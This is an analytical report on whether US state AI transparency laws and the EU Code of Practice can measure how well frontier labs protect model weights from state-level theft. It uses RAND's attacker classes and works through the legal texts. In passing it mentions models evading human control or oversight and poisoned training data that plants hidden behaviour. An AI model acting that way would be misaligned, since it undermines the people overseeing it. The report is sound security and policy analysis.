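# Can transparency laws and codes measure how well frontier AI labs are secured?

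## What the security gap is and what would count as measuring it

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build the most capable AI models. They spend heavily to train a model, then sell access to it while keeping the model itself on servers they control. Governments have begun to ask these companies how they protect their models from theft and tampering. California's SB 53 is in force, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. In the European Union, companies can sign the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which has a chapter on safety and security.

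The security gap is how far a company's protection falls short of what it would need against a given attacker, here a capable state. Readers outside the company would like to work out this gap from these disclosures. Judging whether the documents measure it first requires settling what the company is protecting, from whom, and what unit to measure the gap in.

### What a thief would take

Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and a frontier model has enough of them to fill terabytes of storage. They are the product of all the computing power, data and research the company paid for. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the US research organisation RAND that later work on the subject builds on, gives rough figures for these costs. Training had reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Somebody who copies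 the weights avoids that expense. To run the model, they need its architecture (the layout of the network, which they may be able to infer from the weights) and some computing power, which RAND priced at under half a cent for about 750 words. Those models are old now, but they illustrate how much more it costs to train a model than to run a copy.

A lab has other secrets too, such as a model's architecture, but an engineer can memorize the architecture, and many people need to know it. Weights are bulky, and hardly anyone who works with them needs to read the raw files, so a company can put them behind an interface that lets staff run the model without copying it. Weights are therefore the secret a company has the best chance of guarding, and probably the one whose protection an outsider has the best chance of judging. None of this applies to a model whose developer has already published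 the weights.

A state that could buy a subscription still has reason to steal a model's weights, because the seller can monitor a subscriber's questions, refuse to answer them and close the account, but can do none of this to someone with a copy of the weights. A copy also saves a rival country money and, in China's case, reduces its need for chips. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models Is a National Security Priority* argues that Chinese developers could use American models to get around US controls on semiconductor exports and to draw on billions of dollars of American research. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) argues that once models can do AI research themselves, states would have strong incentives to acquire such a model or to stop a rival from having one.

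Arnold (2025), in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, thinks it very likely that Chinese intelligence services are targeting American labs, but the public record of leaks is short. RAND counted one known case, arguably two, in which one of the best models of its day leaked irreversibly, citing press reports about Meta in 2023 and Mistral in 2024.

### Five attackers and five levels

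RAND sorts attacks into five "operational capacity" classes, OC1 to OC5, by the resources behind a single operation. It pairs each class with a security level, SL1 to SL5, that should stop an attacker of that class. The EU Code relies on the same scale to define the weakest attacker that a signatory must plan for.

| Attacker | People | Time | Budget | What they start with | Matching level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
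| OC1: amateurs | 1, with limited expertise | several days | up to $1,000 | nothing | SL1 |
| OC2: opportunistic professionals | 1, broadly capable | several weeks | up to $10,000 | personal hacking infrastructure | SL2 |
| OC3: crime syndicates and insiders | 10 experienced professionals | several months | up to $1 million | major attack infrastructure (insiders have less money and skill, but real access) | SL3 |
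| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100, from several professions | a year | up to $10 million | vast infrastructure and state resources, such as interception of communications | SL4 |
| OC5: top-priority operations by the very best of them | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | years | up to $1 billion | state infrastructure and access from decades of work | SL5 |

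The numbers have not changed since. RAND revised the report in June 2024, but only to add acknowledgements, correct formatting and extend an appendix on attack methods. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reprints the attacker classes and the levels unchanged, except that it relabels the levels WSL1 to WSL5, with W for weights. It also adds a new set, ISL1 to ISL5, for research know-how.

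The security measures a company must take differ in kind from level to level. SL2 mostly requires applying good ordinary practice everywhere, such as keeping weights on servers and off laptops, requiring multifactor logins for sensitive actions, and getting outside reviews. Its threat model excludes insiders, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks at that level. At SL3, the company reduces the number of people who can access the weights and requires those who still can to use software that makes the weights hard to copy. At SL4, it stops trusting software at the critical points and uses hardware to limit how fast data can leave. At SL5, the weights are kept on a network with no outside connection, except for the copies that serve customers. How to protect those copies to the same standard was an open research problem in 2024, when RAND wrote that achieving SL5 was "currently not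 possible".

Thiergart's group, the SL5 Task Force, wants to make SL5 possible by 2028 or 2029. Its draft of March 2026 assumes the same OC5 attacker, with a thousand people and a billion dollars. It presents the defences as additions to NIST SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls that high-security organisations already use. But the draft has a wider scope than the 2024 description of SL5. It covers tampering and loss of availability as well as theft, and research secrets as well as weights, so a company that met the 2024 description could fail to meet the draft's requirements.

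The higher security levels are defined in weaker terms. A system at SL1 can "likely thwart" its attacker, and one at SL4 can likely thwart *most* standard state operations. A system at SL5 "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most" top-priority ones. "Most" is not a specific rate. If it means 95 percent, and one state makes ten independent attempts on an SL4 company, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40 percent. RAND estimates that the top cyber powers can each mount more than a hundred such operations a year, so ten against one prized target is plausible.

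The people RAND interviewed disagreed about what it takes to stop a state. Their views were similar on SL1 and SL2 but differed on the highest levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. A company with every SL3 measure in place would therefore have no gap on the first view, and a gap that no amount of work could close on the second. RAND offers its lists of measures as rough benchmarks and says they are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime.

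### Money, controls and the attacker withstood

Even if a reader picks OC5 as the attacker, the gap still depends on which quantity they measure: what the company spends (an input), which controls it has in place (a process), or which attacker it could withstand (an outcome).

- Spending gap = yearly cost of holding the required level − present yearly spending
- Control gap = the controls that the required level calls for, minus those in place
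- Outcome gap = required level − achieved level

The control gap is a list, and the number of items on it is a cruder measure. The achieved level is the highest class of attacker the company would actually stop.

These don't have to move together, because attackers choose where to attack. RAND catalogues 38 ways to get at model weights, in nine categories that range from software flaws to bribery to armed break-in, and warns that investing more against one category does not make up for a weakness in another. As a first approximation, then, a company's achieved level is the level of its least protected route.

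Two invented firms each spend $90 million a year on security, and attackers can reach their model weights through software, buildings or staff. Securing one of these routes to level 2 costs $10 million a year, level 3 costs $30 million, level 4 costs $70 million and level 5 costs $200 million. Firm A divides its money equally among the routes. Firm B, whose security chief has a software background, spends $70 million on software. The checklist for each level has 20 controls for software and 10 for each of the other routes, so reaching level 5 on every route takes 200 controls across the five levels.

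| | Firm A | Firm B |
|---|---|---|
| Software | $30 million, level 3 | $70 million, level 4 |
| Buildings | $30 million, level 3 | $10 million, level 2 |
| Staff | $30 million, level 3 | $10 million, level 2 |
| Spending gap to level 5 | $600m − $90m = $510 million | $600m − $90m = $510 million |
| Controls in place | 60 + 30 + 30 = 120 | 80 + 20 + 20 = 120 |
| Controls missing | 80 | 80 |
| Achieved level | 3 | 2 |
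| Outcome gap to level 5 | 2 levels | 3 levels |

Firm A and Firm B have the same budget, the same spending gap and the same number of missing controls, but a criminal gang that would fail against Firm A can get into Firm B by bribing one of its employees. Only the itemised list of controls reveals this difference, because it shows that Firm B's missing controls are the ones for staff and buildings.

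Bribery is also a plausible route. RAND asked its experts how likely each method was to get an attacker closer to the weights, though not necessarily to steal them, at an average technology company with only basic defences. For bribery, they estimated at most 20 percent for an amateur, 60 to 80 percent for a crime syndicate and over 80 percent for a top-priority state operation.

The example simplifies in two ways. First, real operations chain several methods together, so one weak route may not be enough for the attacker if there is another barrier behind it. That is why the benchmarks call for two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. Second, the levels are not evenly spaced. The attacker's budget grows tenfold between OC3 and OC4, and a hundredfold between OC4 and OC5. An outcome gap of two levels is therefore a difference in rank, and a firm that has gained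 one of those levels is not necessarily halfway to closing the gap.

Of the three, an outsider should most want to know the outcome, but outsiders can't observe it directly, and often the company can't either. RAND notes that most advanced intrusions go on for years before anyone discovers them, and many of the national security experts it spoke to said that the vast majority of the top-tier state attacks they knew of had never become public. A year without a known breach could therefore mean that the company stopped every attempt or that it missed one. If the company hires a team of ten people to attack it and they get in, it is below SL3, but if they fail, that is only weak evidence that it could stop a thousand people with a billion dollars.

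Spending has the opposite problem. A finance department can report it to the dollar, but the total reveals little about where the weaknesses are. It is also hard to compare across companies, since a firm with twice as many data centres has to pay more for the same level of security. Controls fall between the two. An inspector can see whether they exist, and the benchmarks link them to the attackers they should stop, though that link rests on expert judgement and is less reliable for the most capable attackers. In practice, a gap in controls is the one an outsider might be able to measure.

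### Why people want the number

The main reason is a suspicion that companies, left to themselves, buy too little security. In *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, Brundage describes how a company may suffer a hack that the public never hears about, which harms users and national security without hurting the company's finances or reputation, and how a company that tightens security on its own slows down its research and products. In a hypothetical case where a theft would cost the firm $1 billion and everyone else $9 billion, a control that lowers the risk by one percentage point is worth $10 million to the firm and $100 million to everyone, including the firm. If the control costs $50 million, the firm will not buy it. The logic is sound, but whether it describes actual labs is less certain, because the evidence consists largely of insiders' impressions. *AI companies are not on track to secure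 model weights*, a summary of a talk, puts most labs at SL2 or SL3 and says that SL5 could take five years of research and development. The Washington Times (2024) reported a story from Edouard Harris of Gladstone AI about a lab security official who was unconcerned about Chinese theft because no model resembling the lab's work had appeared in China. That is alarming if true, but Harris heard it from an insider who was relaying someone else's conversation. Labs also have a commercial motive to guard such valuable files. And a gap does not by itself prove underinvestment, because if SL5 was out of reach in 2024, even a lab spending the right amount had a gap that year.

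### Four tests for a disclosure

A company's statement about its security counts as a measurement only if it uses fixed fields, gives answers that can be compared between firms and checked by others, and is repeated over time. A statement can be honest and informative without meeting these conditions.

With fixed fields, someone other than the company chooses the questions. In a general statement such as "we restrict access to our models", the company can write about whatever it does well. If a field asks how many people can read the raw weights, the company has to give a number or leave a conspicuous blank. That number is useful because the experts RAND consulted disagreed strongly about how low it needs to be. Some insisted that weights cannot be secure unless it falls to roughly the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. A reader who has the number can apply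 whichever view seems right.

Companies' security claims are hard to compare even when they use the same scale. A claim to have reached "level 4" might cover the weights but not the research know-how; Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consider it perfectly reasonable for some companies to combine level 4 for weights (WSL4) with level 2 for know-how (ISL2). "SL5" could mean the 2024 version or the Task Force's broader one, and "sophisticated attackers" could mean a ransomware gang or a foreign intelligence service. Even the number of people with access can't be compared between companies without a rule on whether to count contractors and cloud providers' staff.

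Someone outside the company, though not necessarily the public, must then be able to check whether the answer is true. An auditor can count the accounts with read access to the weights, or test whether a server rejects a device it is supposed to reject, but can't confirm a bare claim that the company would defeat an OC5 operation. Outside checking conflicts with secrecy, since one of the SL4 measures is to designate details of the weight security system as sensitive. A company with better security may have good reason to keep more from the public, so scoring companies on how much they publish could rank them backwards.

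The gap has to be measured repeatedly because both sides of it change. RAND marked several methods of attack, including social engineering and everything specific to AI systems, as ones that could change very rapidly. A company that changes nothing can therefore drop a security level. Readers also can't tell from one answer whether the company is on course for SL5 by 2028 or 2029 or has stopped trying. To tell, they need the company to answer the same question on a schedule, with the same definitions each time.

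This sort of disclosure had official backing in California before SB 53 became law. In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom, who vetoed an earlier AI safety bill that month, asked three senior academics and policy experts to help the state find an approach to generative AI. Their working group's June 2025 report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), calls transparency about developers' security practices "a clear priority", because weights are valuable and so many applications depend on them. It says disclosures should be "available, shareable, legible, and verifiable", criteria that include checking but not repetition. The report treats secrecy as a manageable problem, since companies can publish general information about risks, handle specific vulnerabilities with care, and give commercially sensitive material to the government instead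 of the public.

In their paragraph on security, Bommasani and colleagues move from developers' practices to their *ability* to stop insiders and outsiders from taking unreleased weights, as if describing the practices would establish the ability. Their examples are all controls: insider threat detection, access controls and confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted even while a chip is working on it. For each one, they write that it was unclear whether leading developers had it. They quote no score for security practices, but for three of the four other areas where they want more openness, they quote average scores from the 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rates developers on what they publish, such as 32 percent for the sources of training data and 15 percent for downstream impact.

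## What the state laws make firms disclose about security

Three American states have passed laws that make the largest AI developers publish how they manage catastrophic risk. California was first with SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026 (Center Forward, 2026), and New York and Illinois followed. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026) calls the three laws "what appears to be an intentionally coordinated set". Their security provisions are identical. Each is a single 17-word item on the cybersecurity practices that keep "unreleased model weights" from being modified or transferred without permission by insiders or outsiders.

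How much outsiders can learn about a lab's security from state law depends mostly on how much those 17 words require a company to write.

### Which companies have to publish

The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) sets two tiers of developer. A frontier developer has trained a model using more than 10^26 operations, or has started training one that it intends to take past that threshold. Later training, such as fine-tuning, counts towards the total. A large frontier developer also had, together with its affiliates, more than $500 million in gross revenue in the preceding calendar year. Only large frontier developers have to publish a frontier AI framework, so only they have to write anything about security. Smaller frontier developers have to post a short report when they release a model, with facts such as the languages it supports and its intended uses.

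Revenue is an odd way to decide which firms must describe their security. A start-up could raise $5 billion, spend $1 billion of it training a frontier model and have nothing to sell until the following year. A foreign intelligence service would want its weights as much as a bigger company's, and would probably find them easier to steal. But the start-up wouldn't have to publish anything about security until the calendar year after its revenue passed $500 million. If a large company controlled it, the duty would apply at once, because the parent's revenue counts.

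California's Department of Technology must recommend each year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether to update these definitions, but it can't change them itself. One stated aim is for "large frontier developer" to cover well-resourced developers, and the start-up seems to be one.

### One item out of ten

A frontier AI framework sets out a company's protocols for managing catastrophic risk. SB 53 defines this as the risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in one incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. The company must write the framework, follow it, and publish it on its website. The framework must describe how the company "approaches"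 ten subjects, the seventh of which, in section 22757.12(a)(7), concerns model weights.

Some of the other nine could involve security. The first is about national and international standards, so a company might name NIST SP 800-53, the catalogue of controls that the SL5 Task Force builds on. The fifth is about using third parties to assess whether the company's mitigations work, and the eighth is about responding to critical safety incidents. But a company could address the first with a risk management standard and the fifth with outside testers who check whether the model refuses dangerous requests. It could address all nine without mentioning how it protects its servers.

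The seventh item covers tampering as well as theft. It also covers insiders, whom RAND left out of its threat model for SL2, so a company that described only its defences against outside hackers would not comply.

The security item is narrower in other respects. The California Legislature's definition of a critical safety incident includes unauthorized access to weights as well as modification and exfiltration, but the security item covers only modification and transfer. It therefore leaves out an intruder who runs the model on the company's own servers without copying or changing it. That omission probably matters little to the reader, because many of the same defences stop all three. The wording also leaves unclear whether the company has to describe its defences against poisoned training data. If an attacker slips in documents that teach the model a hidden behaviour, the weights change,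 but during a training run that the company authorised.

SB 53 defines a model weight as a numerical parameter in a frontier model, adjusted through training. Training code, architecture, research know-how and training data fall outside that definition. A firm could therefore comply in full with a framework that omits everything covered by the scale Brass-Gershovich and colleagues built for research secrets.

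The words "in a frontier model" exclude some weights too. A frontier model is one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations. Read literally, that definition does not cover a partly trained model that a spy copies after 9 × 10^25 operations, although the company became a frontier developer on the day training began. A lab can also distill a large model by using its outputs to train a smaller, cheaper one. If that takes 2 × 10^25 operations, the smaller model's weights are probably outside the item, even if it is nearly as capable.

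### What "unreleased" covers

Suppose a company has three models, each trained with more than 10^26 operations. It has published the weights of model A, sells access to model B through an interface while keeping the weights secret, and is still testing model C. The security item clearly covers C and excludes A. It is harder to tell whether it covers B, the kind of model from which the leading labs earn their money.

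The California Legislature defined "deploy" and "model weight" but not "unreleased". The word arguably covers B, because it describes the weights, and the company has never released B's weights to anyone. If the drafters had meant models that are not yet on sale, they could have written "undeployed", since they had already defined deploying as making a model available to a third party. The word is not redundant on this reading, because it excludes A, whose weights nobody needs to guard. SB 53 also directs courts to construe it liberally to achieve its purposes, and a thief with B's weights could do about as much harm as a thief with C's.

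The argument against calling Model B unreleased rests on another part of the same section. Every developer that deploys a frontier model must publish "the release date of the frontier model", even if it sells access and keeps the weights to itself. Model B therefore has a release date, so it's a little strange to call it unreleased. The definition of a critical safety incident also covers the weights of any frontier model and doesn't use the word "unreleased", so the drafters knew how to cover all weights when they wanted to.

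The broad reading is better. The release date refers to the model, but the security item covers the weights, and a company can release a model without releasing its weights. The narrow reading would also end the duty on the day a model goes on sale, when the company starts running copies for customers. RAND did not know how to protect those copies to SL5.

Still, a careful lawyer could defend the narrow reading. If a framework merely repeats the phrase "unreleased model weights", a reader can't tell whether the company is describing how it protects its best-selling model or only the one in testing. The phrase may come from the governor's working group, which the legislature cites in its findings. The group's June 2025 report addressed the theft of unreleased weights. New York and Illinois copied the phrase without defining it, so the same doubt now exists in three states.

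### Would one vague paragraph comply?

Here is an invented security section for a framework:

*We limit access to unreleased model weights to authorised personnel, encrypt the weights in storage, and monitor our systems for unauthorised changes or transfers by employees or outside parties. We regularly review these practices against industry standards.*

This paragraph would probably satisfy California's law, which only requires a company to describe how it "approaches" the subject. It names several practices and covers changes, transfers, insiders and outsiders. But companies at SL2 and SL4 could both publish it truthfully, since "authorised personnel", for example, might mean 15 people or 1,500.

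SB 53 also gives companies a reason to write like this. A large frontier developer has to comply with its own framework and can face a civil penalty if it doesn't. That requirement is sensible, but it makes a precise promise riskier than a vague one. If a developer writes that no more than 40 people can read the raw weights, it breaks the law when it gives access to a forty-first, but it can hardly break a promise that it "limits access".

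The California Legislature said in its findings that some developers' voluntary reporting was not consistent or sufficient, and called for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting". The law's duties are mandatory, but it contains no form or template to standardise the reporting.

SB 53 doesn't require a company to report what it spends on security, how many security staff it employs, which security level it has reached or wants to reach, how its defences performed in any test, or which attacker it is trying to stop. It also doesn't require good security, and a company with weak practices can satisfy the seventh item by describing them accurately.

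### Updates, release reports and confidential summaries

A large frontier developer has to review its framework at least once a year and update it "as appropriate". It doesn't have to publish the results of the review, or even disclose that the review took place. If it makes a material modification to the framework, it has to publish the new version and a justification for the change within 30 days.

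The 30-day rule is probably the most useful part of SB 53 for following a company over time. Readers can save and compare each version of the company's framework, and a company that drops a specific commitment has to explain why. But this only shows changes to the document, and a company's security can change while the document stays the same. Suppose a company raises the number of employees who can read the raw weights from 50 to 100. If its framework gave the number 50, it has to revise the framework or stop complying with it, but if the framework promised only to "limit access", the company has nothing to revise or explain. The law also doesn't define "material".

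The transparency report is a separate document that a developer publishes when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. Developers can include it in the system card they often publish with a model. Large frontier developers have to summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk from the model, the results, how far third-party evaluators were involved, and "other steps taken to fulfill the requirements of the frontier AI framework". None of these items is specifically about security. Since the framework covers security, a company could use the last item to describe how it protects the model's weights, but it could also describe only safety tests there.

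The report is also due only when a company makes a model available to third parties, by which time the model may have been on the company's servers for months. A company never has to report on a model it only uses internally, even if a foreign state might want to steal it.

A large frontier developer has to send OES, California's emergency services office, a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models. The summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the company chooses. They are the only documents that go to the state and not to the public. OES has to let only staff with a specific need to know see them, and they are exempt from California's public records law.

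The law's wording suggests that these confidential summaries need not contain the security details that companies leave out of their public documents. The summaries have to cover only the risks of internal use, and theft from a server is most naturally a risk of storage. The California Legislature listed storage and use as separate activities in its definition of catastrophic risk, which refers to the "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a model. A company can meet the requirement by reporting how it stops its own model from getting around oversight, without saying what it does about Chinese or Russian intelligence. OES may therefore know hardly more about those defenses than a member of the public does.

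### What a company may black out

A developer can redact what it needs to from any of these documents before publishing them to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe the character of each redaction and the reason for it, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years. SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between the developer and the federal government, so a lab that does defence work may have further grounds to withhold information.

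The cybersecurity exception is reasonable, since no lab should publish a map of its network. The problem is that California doesn't require the company to give OES or the attorney general a fuller copy of the framework. The company must keep the unredacted version but has no standing duty to show it to anyone, so the security details it redacts mostly stay inside the company.

A redaction can still be informative. If a company publishes the sentence "No more than [redacted] employees can read the raw weights", readers learn that it has set a limit, and the company must keep the true number on file. But the redaction rule constrains only companies that wrote something specific. A company that published the invented paragraph above would have nothing to redact, so it would have no omission to justify and no fuller text to keep.

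### New York's "in detail"

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it, according to the privacy association IAPP's *The new frontier*. In her accompanying memo, she objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", as quoted in the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed the amendment, S. 8828, on 27 March 2026, according to the legal alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

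The amended text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, closely follows California's law, with the same two tiers of developer, ten subjects and grounds for redaction. It applies to models that a company develops, deploys or operates at least partly in New York, which should include any model on sale to New Yorkers. The main difference for security is that a New York framework "describes in detail how" a company "handles" the ten subjects, while a California framework describes how the company "approaches" them.

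New York's wording improves on California's because a company can describe its approach to security by stating principles, but to describe how it handles security it has to write about what it does. The invented paragraph would probably pass in California but might not in New York. However, New York has no test for how much detail is enough, and "in detail" applies to all ten subjects, so a company could write thirty pages on biological weapons and half a page on model weights. A regulator would then have to argue that half a page was too little.

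New York's stricter wording requires detail, so a company that fears helping attackers will sometimes have to write details down and then redact them. The public can then see where the company removed them, and the company must keep the redacted details for five years. Because one document can serve both states, New York's wording may also shape what Californians read.

New York also gives its regulator a little more control over the confidential summaries. Companies send them to a new office in the Department of Financial Services and need its agreement to follow a schedule other than every three months. The office can pass summaries to other government bodies. In *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, Narayan (2026) proposed that states share such reports through a platform that financial regulators already use. More officials would then read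 the summaries, but the summaries would contain no more information about theft.

New York's exemption for reports on internal use may contain a drafting error. It exempts the reports from the state's freedom of information law if companies make them "pursuant to" section 1421, but the duty to send them is in section 1422. A court would probably read the exemption as covering them anyway, since another clause in section 1422 provides for confidential submission. Someone requesting a report could still argue that the exemption doesn't apply.

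### The ownership statement and section 1429

New York requires a second filing that California doesn't. Under section 1428, a large frontier developer can't develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. The developer files the statement with the same office and renews it every two years, or sooner if its ownership or other reported facts change. The statement covers the company's names, addresses and contacts. A privately held company also has to list everyone who owns at least 5 percent, and anyone who did in the past five years. If the ultimate parent is publicly traded, the list covers only owners of 50 percent or more, which may be only the parent.

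Ownership matters somewhat to security because a foreign state could seek influence over a lab by investing in it, and a regulator could check the list of owners for such investments. But the list doesn't show how the company protects its weights, and the public may not see it. The New York State Senate text requires the office to publish a list of the companies that have filed, without their contact details, but doesn't make clear whether that list will include their owners.

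The office is new. *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (Spangler, 2026) reported its first full-time hire in September. The office's registration portal opened on 10 November, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026), and companies have until 1 January 2027 to register. A week after the portal opened, the state's attorney general announced a unit to enforce the law, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

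This office's actions could matter more than the wording of the framework clause, because section 1429 authorises it to adopt rules to implement the law "as needed". The office also "may consider additional reporting or publication requirements" if it determines that doing so would serve safety and transparency. The section gives an expressly open-ended list of examples: information from after a critical safety incident, sharing plans and protocols, and the transmission of frameworks to the office.

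Security reporting isn't among the examples, but it easily fits the purpose. The verb "consider" is the weak point. A developer fighting a new rule could argue that the power to consider requirements doesn't include the power to impose them, and that a rule to implement the law can't create a duty the law doesn't contain. That argument seems strained, since there would be little reason to let an office consider requirements it could never adopt. The office also has a second, less noticeable route in section 1428, which requires the disclosure statement to contain "all the information required by the office".

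California has nothing comparable. The only regulations that SB 53 allows OES to write would let companies meet their incident reporting duties by following an equivalent federal rule. California's legislature would have to pass another law to add a security field.

### The security protocol New York gave up

The version that Hochul signed in December 2025, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), centred on a different document, a "safety and security protocol". The protocol's security clauses are quite different from those of the framework that replaced it. In Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*, a practitioner named Borgia sees "a lot of similarities" between the two, which may be true of the documents as a whole.

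The protocol had to describe "reasonable administrative, technical, and physical cybersecurity protections" for frontier models within the developer's control. If successfully implemented, these protections had to appropriately reduce the risk of unauthorised access or misuse leading to critical harm, "including by sophisticated actors". (Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage.) This wording avoids several of the problems above. It covers access, and it applies to models "within the large developer's control", which includes those sold through an interface and avoids disputes about the word "unreleased". It also requires physical and administrative protections, not only technical ones. The invented Firm B would have found it harder to conceal its neglect of buildings and staff in a document with all three headings.

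The protocol also had to describe protections that met a standard of adequacy, whereas the framework can describe any practices. That standard was loose, and the law did not define "sophisticated actors". But the standard did refer to an attacker, and neither California's law nor New York's amended law does.

The December version let developers redact the published protocol for reasons such as public safety, trade secrets and privacy. The list did not include cybersecurity, though public safety could have covered some of the same details. More importantly, the attorney general and the state's homeland security division could obtain a copy on request, with redactions only where federal law required them. Regulators could therefore have read security details that were withheld from the public, and the amended law has no equivalent provision. Developers also had to keep records of the tests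 they used to assess a model, in enough detail for a third party to repeat them. Most of those would have been tests of the model's behaviour, with security tests included only if a developer had made them part of an assessment.

Coverage also differed, because a large developer was one that had trained a frontier model and spent more than $100 million on computing power for training such models, whatever its revenue. The start-up with $5 billion and no sales would therefore have had to publish a protocol before deploying its model. Certain distilled models counted as frontier models if they cost more than $5 million to train.

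New York's amendment added, among other things, the confidential summaries, the new office, the rule-making power and the words "in detail". But it made the security clause less specific by replacing a description of three kinds of protection against sophisticated attackers with California's 17 words.

### Illinois adds an auditor

Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center. The bill had passed the Illinois House 110–0 and the Senate 52–5, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). The enacted text, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, has the same security item, also seventh of ten. It returns to California's word "approaches" and omits New York's "in detail". It has similar redaction rules and requires an ownership statement like New York's, which companies renew every year.

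Illinois also requires the risk assessment summaries in a transparency report to be machine-readable, which makes them easier to compare. This requirement doesn't cover the framework, which contains the security item.

Illinois's major addition is an annual independent audit. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) points out that neither California nor New York requires one. Starting on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after it first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later, a company must hire a third party to audit its compliance with the section that contains the framework duties. Neither side can have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the findings. The auditor gets access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the company has published, but the company can insist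 that the auditor read them on its premises and take no notes.

In Illinois, the auditor's report must state whether the company has substantially complied, describe any material deviations, explain the methods used and give a detailed assessment of the company's "internal controls". Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general. These officials can also request access to the report, but again with redactions. The auditor may therefore be the only outsider who reads the redacted passages.

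The auditor has to determine the company's compliance with its own framework, so what the audit involves depends on what the company wrote. If the framework allows at most 40 people to access the raw weights, the auditor can count the accounts. If it only limits access to authorised personnel, the auditor can stop after confirming that there is an authorisation list. A company whose security would stop only an amateur could therefore pass, as long as it had never claimed more.

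The clause's only example of "internal controls" is the appointment of senior staff responsible for implementation, which suggests that the drafters meant management procedures. An auditor could read the phrase more broadly, to include controls on who can copy the weights. The auditor must be competent to perform the audit and have experience of employing or contracting with experts in the safety of frontier models. There is no separate requirement for expertise in computer security, and someone who is good at testing whether a model will help with a bioweapon may not know how to break into a data centre.

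### Who receives what, and from when

The Illinois framework duty starts a year after the rest of the law, so no Illinois audit can provide information about a company's security before 2028. Every published document in the table is subject to redaction, and every duty applies to large frontier developers. Smaller frontier developers must provide only the basic part of the transparency report.

| State | Duty | Recipient | In force from |
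|---|---|---|---|
| California | Framework, with one item on securing unreleased weights | Public | 1 January 2026 |
| California | Modified framework and justification, within 30 days | Public | 1 January 2026 |
| California | Transparency report at deployment, with no security field | Public | 1 January 2026 |
| California | Summaries of internal-use risk, quarterly or on the company's own reasonable schedule | OES, in confidence | 1 January 2026 |
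| California | Unredacted text, kept for five years | Nobody outside the company | 1 January 2026 |
| New York | Framework "in detail", with the same security item; modifications within 30 days | Public | 1 January 2027 |
| New York | Transparency report at deployment, with no security field | Public | 1 January 2027 |
| New York | Summaries of internal-use risk, quarterly or on an agreed schedule | Office in the Department of Financial Services, in confidence | 1 January 2027 |
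| New York | Ownership statement, every two years | The same office; the public gets a list of filers | 1 January 2027 |
| New York | Unredacted text, kept for five years | Nobody outside the company | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois | Ownership statement, every year | Emergency management agency; the public gets a list of filers | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois | Transparency report at deployment, with machine-readable summaries | Public | 1 January 2027 |
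| Illinois | Summaries of internal-use risk, quarterly or on an agreed schedule | Emergency management agency, in confidence | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois | Framework, with the same security item; modifications within 30 days | Public | 1 January 2028 |
| Illinois | Annual audit of compliance | Auditor sees unredacted documents; the public, the agency and the attorney general get a redacted report | 1 January 2028, or 90 days after the company qualifies if later |

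## What the EU Code makes signatories report, and who may read it

Unlike the three American laws, the EU Code of Practice makes a company say which attacker it is trying to stop. It also makes the company describe all the protections in place. But the company gives these answers to the AI Office, the European Commission body that supervises general-purpose AI models, and the public gets a summary at most.

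### Article 55 and the Code

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk" to ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. Systemic risk is a risk of large-scale harm from capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. New models have had to comply since 2 August 2025, but the European Commission couldn't enforce the duty until a year later, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

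Article 55 does not define "adequate". *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) sets out ten commitments for companies that want a more detailed standard, and the sixth is about security.

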